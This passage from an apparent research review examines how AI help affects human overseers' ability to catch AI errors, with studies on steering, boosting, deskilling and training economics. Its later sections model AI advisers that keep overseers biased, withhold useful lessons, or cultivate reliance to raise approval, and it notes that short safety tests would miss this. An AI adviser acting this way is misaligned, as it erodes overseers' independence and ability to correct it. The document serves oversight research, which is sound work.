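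Subtasks could also steer people. In an example that Shi and colleagues picked for its large effect, raters chose between two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. All three unaided raters chose the first reply, as the user had. For other raters, the AI broke the choice into smaller questions, such as which reply was more empathetic, and filled in answers that favoured the second reply. All three raters who saw this breakdown chose the second reply. On a different task, about cultural knowledge, the AI filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

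Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drop in corrections. They collected the three sets of ratings in separate studies during July and August 2026, and they can't confirm from their records that they assigned people to the sets at random. The people who worked with help may therefore have differed from those who worked without it. The groups also varied in size. For example, only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, and 43 judged them with subtasks.

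Processing errors can also distort this kind of comparison. In an early version of the data, some questions had about seven unaided ratings each but only three aided ones, which made unaided people look better because larger groups vote more accurately. On another task, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of their formatting. Shi and colleagues corrected both problems. They also measured corrections against the answers the AI gave when it worked alone, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw.

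Even so, the help probably explains at least part of the drop. If the people with help had merely been less able, they should also have done worse on cases where the AI was right, but they did better. Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern when they showed raters verdicts with reasoning.

### Combining unaided judgements with the AI's

If help makes people repeat an AI's mistakes, they could instead judge alone and have their answers combined with the AI's afterwards. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and unaided people were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. Picking the right answer whenever either had it would therefore give 78.0% accuracy. Using ratings from people who saw candidate answers would lower that maximum to about 72%, because those people corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors.

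People also complemented each AI better than the other AI did. Sonnet and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes, while people's mistakes overlapped less with either model's. On the items held back for testing, choosing perfectly between the two AIs' answers would give 74.9% accuracy, while choosing perfectly between one AI's answers and a group of people's would give 78% to 79%. The people were slightly less accurate than Sonnet or Gemini, so the most accurate second judge isn't always the most useful.

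Real selectors fell far short of the ceiling. Shi and colleagues tested several selection rules on 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Across all the test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided people reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone.

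It is hard to know whose answer to use. Selection rules usually rely on confidence, which is only a rough guide to who is right. A randomly chosen correct answer from Sonnet has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini and 50% by chance. The problem was worst on tasks about safety and deception, where three of the selection methods all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% on the other tasks.

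Xu and colleagues had a similar result. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3% when they combined people's unaided answers with the AI's, but their study was far too small to distinguish this difference from chance. People corrected the AI on only 8.9% of the questions, and on deception the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

Jain and colleagues had more success with fact-checking, where the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. They accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority verdict of several unaided raters. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters saw selected quotations. Both gains were statistically significant. But the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested the method on, so it might do less well on new ones. Some of the raters who saw quotations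 had also taken part in earlier rounds, and practice may explain part of their advantage.

Sending only low-confidence cases to people is risky if the AI might have a hidden aim, because it could be confidently wrong in the cases that matter most. A company could instead have people judge a sample of plans regardless of the AI's confidence, and look more closely whenever they disagree with the AI. In Shi and colleagues' data, only one of the two, Sonnet or the unaided people, was right on 28.2% of the items, so at least that share would need another look. This would be expensive, but nobody would need to know in advance whether to trust the AI or the people.

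### Which kinds of help were boosts

The table below classifies each kind of help by its design. Help that presents the AI's own verdict counts as steering, while help that only gives people material to reason with counts as a short-term boost. Help that does both, or argues for several verdicts, counts as mixed. This classification doesn't come from the studies, so the last column is an interpretation.

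| Kind of help | Study | Effect on accuracy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with reasoning and evidence | Jain and colleagues | Better where the AI was right, worse where it was wrong | Steering |
| Selected quotations and search results | Jain and colleagues | Better where the AI was right, no significant change where it was wrong | Short-term boost |
| Search results alone | Jain and colleagues | No significant change | Short-term boost |
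| One-round debate | Jain and colleagues | No significant change | Mixed |
| Arguments for both answers before a conversation | Recchia and colleagues | No overall gain, but better where the AI was wrong in an unplanned analysis | Mixed |
| Research questions added to the AI's answer | Recchia and colleagues | No overall gain | Mixed |
| The AI's two most likely answers | Xu and colleagues | Better where the AI was right, no significant change where it was wrong | Mixed |
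| Up to three candidate answers in random order | Shi and colleagues | Better where the AI was right, worse where it was wrong | Mixed |
| Subtasks with answers filled in | Shi and colleagues | Better where the AI was right, worse where it was wrong | Mixed |

Selected quotations provide the best evidence that a short-term boost can help overseers without making them repeat the AI's mistakes. But that evidence comes from one task and one AI, and search results alone, also a short-term boost, made no difference. The mixed forms of help are harder to judge. In Shi and colleagues' data, candidate answers and pre-filled subtasks seem to have worked much like steering, even though both were designed to leave the decision to the rater.

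None of the four teams tested a long-term boost by using an AI to teach overseers a skill and then measuring how well they judged without the AI. Recchia and colleagues gave everyone in their first study tips on questioning an AI, such as asking for specific facts first, but had no untrained group for comparison.

Jain and colleagues came closest, though unintentionally. By their last round of experiments, their raters had practised the task, and unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Selected quotations then no longer helped on the sentences where the AI was least confident, and help that included the AI's verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. They suggest building an AI that teaches raters, but they didn't test one.

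## Whether building competence works and keeps pace with steering

Nobody seems to have tried Jain and colleagues' suggestion of an AI that teaches fact-checkers, but researchers have tested AI teaching on school pupils, chess grandmasters and people learning to plan. For a boost-only rule to work, overseers have to learn from the AI's help, and what they learn has to stay worth teaching as the AI they oversee improves.

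### Experiments that left no room for learning

Most experiments on AI advice can't show whether people learn from it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 74 studies that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every study measured people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the three in two ways:

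Augmentation = people with AI − people alone

Synergy = people with AI − the better of people alone and AI alone

One of the experiments they discuss shows why the choice matters. It used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still 4 points below the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help, which was better than either the people or the AI did alone.

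On average across the studies, people performed better with AI help than without it (augmentation of 0.64), but the combination performed worse than the stronger of the two alone (synergy of −0.23). Both figures are Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. An organisation that cared only about performance would therefore, on average, have done better to use whichever was stronger, the person or the AI, alone.

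Overseers need a high correction rate more than they need synergy, though strong synergy guarantees some corrections. In the bird task, the AI alone was right in 73 of every 100 cases and the pair in 90, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors (63%). The hotel figures are consistent with people correcting none of the AI's errors.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 studies and found that few gave people a chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (telling participants the right answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed during the study.

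Synergy was higher where people got feedback, especially when the AI also explained its output.

| What people received | Results pooled | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can find out how reliable the AI is. That is plausible. If a monitor labels step nine safe with the explanation "these records look unused", the engineer can't tell whether that reason is good or merely convincing unless they sometimes learn what happened to the records.

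But the evidence is tentative. The positive estimate rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues checked the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, but an unrecorded factor could still explain it. Berger's team also includes Hertwig and Herzog, who have championed boosting for years. However, the true benefit of feedback could be larger than the estimate, because most studies reported only averages over all cases, which mix people's early mistakes with whatever they learned later.

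In the three studies that had data on individual cases, participants learned to align with better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This skill raises accuracy, but it could also lower an overseer's correction rate, because someone who has repeatedly seen an AI be right has good reason to stop correcting it.

Good feedback is also hard to get in oversight. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from feedback that is late or noisy. A company may discover months later that step nine of a plan deleted something important. Practicing on old plans with known outcomes would avoid this problem if the old plans fail in the same ways as the new ones.

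Newer studies haven't settled the matter. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI. Their October 2026 run covers 420 papers. The estimates were 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy, the latter based on the 171 results that included the AI working alone. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. Humans have audited only 30 papers at each stage of the pipeline. Vaccaro and colleagues also say the estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills.

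### AI as a teacher

To find out whether AI can build competence, someone has to teach people with it and then test them. The most literal attempt is "AI-powered boosting", a method that Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, developed further. It treats a decision as a series of look-ups, each of which costs time and effort. An algorithm then searches by trial and error for the strategy with the highest value, where

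Value of a strategy = expected payoff of the final choice − cost of the time and thought it takes

A second program reduces that strategy to a few rules, and a third turns the rules into plain instructions. For the engineer, the instructions might read: "Open the steps that delete or overwrite data until you find one without a backup. If you find one, reject the plan."

In their first experiment, 42 people clicked on points in a network to reveal hidden numbers. Half followed a flowchart produced by an earlier version of the method, and half followed short step-by-step instructions that the researchers wrote by hand. The share of clicks that matched the AI's strategy was 68.8% with the flowchart and 85.2% with the instructions, and people using the instructions took 21 seconds per round instead of 32. An earlier group, who had no aid and were trying to score well, matched the strategy on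 31% of clicks. The experiment measured comprehension, since the researchers told people to follow the instructions as exactly as they could. In a second experiment, instructions generated by the algorithm significantly improved how well people planned a road trip and chose a mortgage.

These aids are short-term boosts, because they stay on the screen during the decision. Frederick Callaway and colleagues had already built a long-term version of the same idea. Their tutor praised learners for a good look-up and made them wait after a bad one, longer for worse mistakes. The learners then planned better without the tutor in a different version of the game. Becker and colleagues still chose to work on aids because, they argued, training on a simple task rarely transfers to the more complex problems people face in real life. This argument should worry supporters of a boost-only rule, since it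 comes from people who want AI boosting to succeed.

The method also needs a designer to describe the problem in advance, including what counts as a good result. That's easy with a mortgage, where the best choice is the cheapest. With an AI agent's plans, the method might produce a good order for inspecting the steps, but it can't determine what the company should regard as harm.

Chess offers a more hopeful case, because the AI there is far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that don't appear in human games. They kept the ideas that another program could learn from examples, and picked positions to illustrate them. Four leading grandmasters tried some of the positions and studied AlphaZero's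 moves, and all four then did better on new positions based on the same ideas.

The study had four players and no comparison group, so some of that improvement may have come from practice. It is still strong evidence that people can learn something from a system that has far surpassed them. But the grandmasters had trained in chess for most of their lives, and teaching them badly would not have served AlphaZero's objective.

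The clearest evidence that AI help can fail to build competence comes from schools. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. One group used an ordinary chatbot, and another used a tutor version that offered hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving away the answer. During practice, the chatbot raised students' scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without it.

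The tutor avoided the damage, but despite the gains during practice, it gave students no measurable advantage on the exam. Someone who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both versions were teaching mathematics. An employer who measures overseers only while they are using the AI could make the same mistake.

A lesson can also backfire. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which some consultants got GPT-4, others got GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt engineering (how to write instructions for an AI), and a third group got no AI. The figures below are for a business problem the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

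| Help | Correct answers | Average time | Rated coherence of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and the overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The trained consultants were the fastest and wrote the most coherent answers, and they were wrong most often. The difference in accuracy between the two GPT-4 groups falls just short of statistical significance when calculated from these averages, so the overview may not have made things worse, but it didn't help. It taught people to get more out of the AI, while this task required knowing when not to rely on it. On tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants who had seen the overview produced slightly better work than those with GPT-4 alone. An overseer's training has to cover the AI's failures, which a course on working with AI may well leave out.

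### Skills that fade while the AI is on

Overseers can also lose competence they already had. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without the AI. The share of unaided colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

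That is a drop of about a fifth in a few months among experienced specialists. But the study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so changes in which patients had unaided examinations, or in how busy the doctors were, could explain part of the drop.

A randomised trial with software engineers points the same way, though it concerns learning a new skill rather than losing an old one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 engineers to complete a task with a programming library they didn't know, some of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to oversight. Among the engineers who used the AI, those who asked it to explain concepts did better than those who let it write the code.

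If skills fade, training has to offset that loss as well as add new skill. Suppose the engineer catches 40% of the AI's errors today but would catch only 32% after a year of approving plans with an AI's help. A course that keeps the rate at 40% would show no gain on a before-and-after test, yet it is worth as much as one that raises a stable rate by eight points. Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School suggests taking the AI away from time to time, a cheaper way to keep people in practice.

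### What a lesson has to catch to pay for itself

Training takes overseers away from their work, so a company will want to know what it gets in return. A simple sum gives a first answer:

Extra errors caught = cases reviewed × the AI's error rate × gain in correction rate

Suppose the engineer reviews 2,000 plans, the AI adviser misjudges 5% of them, and training raises the correction rate by eight percentage points. Then the engineer catches 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 8 more errors. If the course costs $4,000, including the engineer's time, it breaks even when an average error does $500 of damage. These inputs are illustrative, and the break-even point is very sensitive to them.

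| Plans reviewed | AI's error rate | Gain in correction rate | Extra errors caught | Damage per error needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 8 points | 8 | $500 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 2 points | 2 | $2,000 |
| 500 | 5% | 8 points | 2 | $2,000 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 8 points | 1.6 | $2,500 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 8 points | 0.16 | $25,000 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 8 points | 16 | $250 |

At forty plans a day, the engineer reviews 2,000 plans in ten weeks and 20,000 in two years. Whether a lesson is worth teaching depends on how many plans the engineer reviews before it goes out of date. "This agent often assumes that a backup exists" may stop being true with the next update, so the benefits of that lesson would have to outweigh the effort of learning it within weeks. "Check anything you can't undo" should stay useful for years, which is a reason to teach general habits even if they catch fewer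 errors at first.

The sum leaves out the plans that the AI judges correctly, of which there are 1,900 in the first row of the table. If the course makes the engineer more suspicious and accuracy on those plans falls by one percentage point, the engineer blocks 19 good plans to catch 8 bad ones. This is still worthwhile if letting a bad plan through does at least two and a half times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is surely true of a deletion without a backup, but probably not of a plan that renames some files.

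Improvement in the AI weakens the case for training in two ways. The AI makes fewer errors, and those that remain are likely to be harder for a person to spot, so the same course yields a smaller gain. If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1% while the gain from training shrinks from eight points to two, the number of extra errors caught drops from 8 to 0.4, and the break-even damage rises from $500 to $10,000. With steering, an overseer who follows the AI's verdict benefits from every improvement immediately, without learning anything.

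Training can still be worth paying for. A wiped customer database could easily cost more than $10,000, and an AI with a hidden aim could do far more damage. A trained overseer can recoup the cost of training by catching a weak AI's ordinary slips, but with a strong AI the overseer is closer to insurance. A company has to be willing to pay for protection it may not use for months.

### When the AI alone does better

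In a 2024 analysis of pooled experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues split the results by whether people or the AI performed better alone. On average, the combination outperformed both where people beat the AI (synergy of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI beat people (−0.54). No other factor they examined was as strongly associated with synergy.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, competence improves both the overseer's own judgements and the decision about whether to rely on them or on the AI. This is probably the best argument for boosting in the literature on AI advice. But it is a hypothesis drawn from comparing different tasks, and nobody in these studies raised people's ability on one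 task to see whether synergy became positive.

A fact-checking experiment shows how quickly a lead can disappear. In the August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky showed people an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, and then asked for their own verdict. If the AI's estimate is *x*, and its estimates are well calibrated, following it gives the right answer with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Call people's accuracy after seeing the estimate *V*(*x*). The best policy leaves a statement to people only where

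*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

When the AI's estimate is 90%, people would have to be right more than 90% of the time to do better than the AI. In the experiment, people were more accurate than the AI only when its estimate was between about 33% and 69%.

With GPT-4o, which participants used in 2024, 45.5% of statements fell in that range. Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming people would respond to its estimates in the same way.

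| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people see the estimate and decide every case | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy if people decide only where they do better | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

In two years, the benefit of having people involved at all fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4 (the small mismatch with the table comes from rounding). Giving them the final say on everything went from a slight benefit to a loss of more than three points. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes by hand, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the dataset.

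These are predictions in which people never get better at the task. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test training, but they estimated what it might achieve. Their participants relied too little on the AI, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their distrust of the AI by only 0.1. In an earlier study by the same two lead researchers and their colleagues, radiologists distrusted the AI but weren't overconfident, so a lesson that suits one group of overseers could be wrong for another.

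A lesson about people's own overconfidence would count as a boost on any definition, and it would lead them to follow the AI more often. That's an improvement for ordinary fact-checking, but for an overseer who is there in case the AI's aims are bad, it creates the main danger of steering. Making overseers more competent can make them less independent, and a rule that allows only boosts protects their competence but not their independence.

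However, overseers can improve on the AI's verdicts without being more accurate on average, as long as they are more accurate on some kinds of plan and know which ones. Suppose the AI misjudges 100 of the 2,000 plans, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 plans that involve backups. An engineer who is right 85% of the time about backups, and mediocre at everything else, can judge those 100 plans and follow the AI on the rest. The number of correct verdicts on backup plans then rises from 60 to 85, and overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96.25%. An engineer who was 85% accurate on every plan and judged them all would lower overall accuracy to 85%.

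Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a similar view from the operations researcher Gérard Cachon. He regards knowing when to leave a task to the AI and when to step in as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output. Such a narrow skill can keep pace with improving AI for longer than general competence can, as long as someone keeps checking where the AI is still weak.

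### Where people still lead

Judging research proposals is one such area, and it matters for AI safety because developers want AI to take over more of the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 comparisons where a researcher felt strongly and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

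Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The test does favour people, because the right answers are other researchers' opinions and nobody knows which proposals would have worked. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong wrote that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, which isn't far behind.

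Discussion between partners in the experiment was also a simple boost that needed no AI. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues from the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on the preferences they felt strongly about. Some of the rise comes from dropping the weaker preferences. But the discussions also exposed clear errors, such as a researcher having misread the proposal. Partners also couldn't raise the figure just by giving in to each other, because it measured agreement with the other pair.

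Writing good proposals seems to be hard for AI as well. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish. In blinded reviews, experts marked the AI's ideas down least for presentation and most for expected success. Hong (2026) tested six recent models on more ordinary work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, using real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

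Results differ when there is a score to aim at. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten failures in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' strongest methods significantly reduced those failures, and also worked on a benchmark held back for testing and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

This contrast is a problem for boosting. People and AI both learn best from quick, accurate feedback. Where such feedback exists, developers can train a model on it, and the model will probably overtake the overseers however good their training is. Where it doesn't exist, as with research proposals, people may stay ahead, but it is hard to teach them to improve because nobody can tell them when they were right. Boosting should work best in the narrow range between these situations, where a company has a modest number of cases with known outcomes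 that it can use to train its people and keep out of the AI's training data.

### Cost pressure and the legal floor

A company may not provide training even where it would be worthwhile. Cachon points out that better AI makes careful checking more expensive to motivate, because workers can see that a check is unlikely to find anything. Suppose a careful check finds 80% of errors and takes extra effort that the engineer values at $1. If 5% of plans contain an error, one check in 25 finds one, so a bonus of $25 per error found would just cover the effort. If only 0.5% of plans contain an error, one check in 250 finds one, and the bonus has to be $250. Even a bonus may not be enough, since Jain and colleagues offered one for accurate fact-checking and over-reliance persisted.

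The same arithmetic applies to the employer. Steering raises both throughput and overall accuracy, and the gains show up in this quarter's figures. Those figures also show the hours lost to training, but not the accidents it prevents. If a competitor lets its reviewers follow the AI and ships twice as fast, a manager will find it hard to defend a course that helps reviewers catch eight more errors in ten weeks. It will be harder still after the AI improves and the course helps them catch only one more. Even a careful manager might cancel it, because on the measures most companies keep, cancelling looks right until an expensive error gets through.

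Law could stop this by requiring competence regardless of what competitors do. The EU's AI Act begins to do so. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use those systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. These duties don't apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027.

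The Act sets a low minimum. Its duties cover only the systems it classes as high-risk, and an agent that tidies a customer database probably isn't one of them. The Act doesn't quantify "necessary competence", so a company could offer a half-day course, record attendance and never measure a correction rate. The two articles also don't forbid steering as such. Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is weak protection, given that Jain and colleagues' raters over-relied on the AI's verdict even with a warning on the screen.

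Aviation has a higher minimum standard of competence. Airline pilots have to pass regular proficiency checks, usually in a simulator, where examiners give them failures they may never meet in service. A pilot who fails can't carry passengers until they pass. The checks are expensive, but no airline can gain a competitive advantage by skipping them. An equivalent standard for AI overseers would have to specify which errors they must be able to catch and how often, and Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act specify neither.

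## Whether an AI adviser has reason to build competence

Even a strict legal standard for overseers' competence would not settle who teaches them. If an AI adviser does, what it teaches will depend on what its training rewards. In this section, an adviser "has reason" to build competence if doing so raises that reward, whether or not the AI has anything like motives. Two formal models suggest that an adviser often has no such reason, even when teaching is easy.

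### A policymaker who can remove a bias for free

In *Nudge Versus Boost: Agency Dynamics under Libertarian Paternalism*, Hertwig and Ryall (2020) ask whether a policymaker who could instantly cure people of a bias for free would do so. They deliberately make boosting easy, since a policymaker who would withhold a free boost has even less reason to provide one that takes time and money.

The game has two players, a policymaker and a person with a bias, and it repeats indefinitely. In each round both players see the context, such as a medical test result, and the person then has to choose between two actions. One of the actions is better for the person. The policymaker may prefer the same action or the other one. Before the person chooses, the policymaker makes one of three moves:

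- do nothing, so that the person acts on mistaken beliefs;
- nudge, which changes how the context looks to the person in that round;
- boost, which permanently corrects the person's beliefs and makes all later nudges useless.

The person gains 1 point for choosing the action that suits them and loses 1 point otherwise. The policymaker gains or loses a point depending on whether the person chooses the action the policymaker prefers. The person never learns from bad results, so only a boost can remove the bias.

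In a single round, a policymaker who shares the person's goal can do equally well with a boost or a nudge that works. Over many rounds the two differ, because a policymaker who nudges can still boost later but can never nudge again after boosting. Leaving the bias in place therefore has what Hertwig and Ryall call option value.

The policymaker boosts if the two players' interests agree in every context, but only because the model assumes that a policymaker who loses nothing by boosting will be kind enough to do it. If their interests conflict in one of the two contexts and nudges work in both, the policymaker never boosts. Suppose an AI adviser and an engineer favour the same verdict on 99 plans out of 100. The adviser can get its preferred verdict on all 100 by nudging, but would get it on only 99 after a boost. It therefore never boosts, however rare the conflict is.

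### When boosting pays

The result changes if nudges don't work where the players agree. A boost is then the only way to get the right action there, but it costs the policymaker the use of nudges where they disagree. The choice depends on patience. Let γ be the value today of a point due next round, so that γ = 0.9 means a point loses a tenth of its value by arriving one round later. Suppose the players agree in a share *p* of rounds, and every payoff is a certain gain or loss of 1. When a round of agreement arrives, boosting is worthwhile if

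1 + (γ / (1 − γ)) × (*p* − (1 − *p*)) ≥ 0, which means γ ≤ 1 / (2(1 − *p*))

If the players conflict in 60% of rounds, the policymaker boosts only if γ is at most 0.83. If they conflict in half the rounds or fewer, the policymaker boosts at any level of patience. Hertwig and Ryall's printed condition gives 0.67 instead of 0.83, apparently because of an error in simplifying the sum, but the pattern is the same. Impatient policymakers boost because they care about the correct action now and little about the future nudges they give up.

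Hertwig and Ryall illustrate the conflict with an elderly man whose symptoms could mean colitis or, in 5% of cases, colon cancer. He wants natural remedies for colitis and conventional treatment for cancer. The policymaker mostly wants the reverse, because drugs often work against colitis, while cancer treatment at his age is expensive and adds little to his life. Without either intervention, the man takes the test result at face value and makes the choice that suits him 90% of the time. A boost would raise this to 95%, while the policymaker's nudges would cut it to 10%. The model would give the same result even if the policymaker sincerely wanted to help him.

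Holding the policymaker to account helps somewhat. In another version of the game, the policymaker serves for three rounds and earns a bonus if the person's total score at the end isn't negative. The policymaker always nudges in the first round. If that goes badly for the person and the bonus is large enough, the policymaker boosts in the second round. If it happens to go well, the policymaker keeps nudging. So the threat of dismissal leads the policymaker to boost only after the person has noticed some harm.

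### What carries over to an AI adviser

The option value of a bias carries over most directly to AI advisers. An adviser rewarded for getting plans approved benefits when an engineer overlooks missing backups, and teaching the engineer to check for them would permanently end that benefit. Even if the adviser never reasons this way, a company that keeps the versions of an adviser with the highest approval rates would tend to discard those that teach engineers to reject plans.

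Accountability probably carries over poorly from the model to real oversight. The person in the model sees a score after every round, but feedback on an overseer's decisions can arrive months late. A company could replace its adviser after a bad year, but it would first have to trace its losses to the adviser's failure to teach the overseer.

Even a well-meaning adviser may have no reason to build competence. Hertwig and Ryall also consider a policymaker who wants exactly what the person wants but has the same bias. This policymaker does nothing, because the person's choices already look correct. Similarly, an AI that learned from human judgements may share its overseers' blind spots. It would then have no reason to teach them about those blind spots.

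The model is too optimistic about boosts because it assumes that a boost corrects all of a person's beliefs at once and protects the person from every later nudge. Real lessons are partial, and an adviser can choose one that serves its own ends, as the backup lesson in the 100-plans example showed. An adviser may therefore have reason to teach some things while leaving in place the biases that are useful to it.

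### An adviser that can only talk

In Hertwig and Ryall's game, the person's weakness is there from the start. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that creates the weakness. The adviser can't act on the world, and the person is free to ignore its advice. In the paper's example, someone starts asking an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

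Reliance, written ε, is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, people do what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes from one round to the next:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. Because of the factor 1 − ε, reliance grows more slowly as less independent behaviour remains.

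Suppose η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and the engineer starts with no reliance on the adviser. Reliance is 10% after one round, 18.5% after two and about 54% after ten. It stops rising when the amount gained equals the amount lost:

0.05ε = 0.1(1 − ε), so ε = 0.1 / 0.15 = 2/3

The engineer ends up following the adviser on two plans out of three. Oberman deliberately leaves the quality of the advice out of the equation to find guarantees that hold even if the advice is bad.

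### Why longer relationships favour reliance

In each round the adviser can either answer as helpfully as possible or cultivate reliance. Its reward is the person's approval. A message that cultivates reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by *c* immediately. But a reliant person second-guesses the adviser less and rates the same answer higher, which adds α × ε to approval in every round. Cultivating reliance therefore increases the adviser's total reward if the relationship lasts long enough.

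Oberman's example sets α = 1, *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, with no fading. One cultivating message at the start raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. In a session of *n* rounds the discounted gain is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

| Rounds in the session | Later approval gained | Immediate approval lost | Does cultivating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.1 | No |
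| 15 | 0.097 | 0.1 | No |
| 16 | 0.102 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 30 | 0.147 | 0.1 | Yes |
| No limit | 0.190 | 0.1 | Yes |

The adviser's best policy is never to cultivate reliance in fifteen-round sessions, but to start doing so in sixteen-round ones. The adviser is the same in both cases, so a safety test that used short sessions would reveal no problem. With no limit on the number of rounds, the adviser would cultivate reliance for 64 rounds and stop when it reached about 47%, because the remaining gains would be too small to justify continuing. With γ = 0.99, it would continue until reliance reached about 90%.

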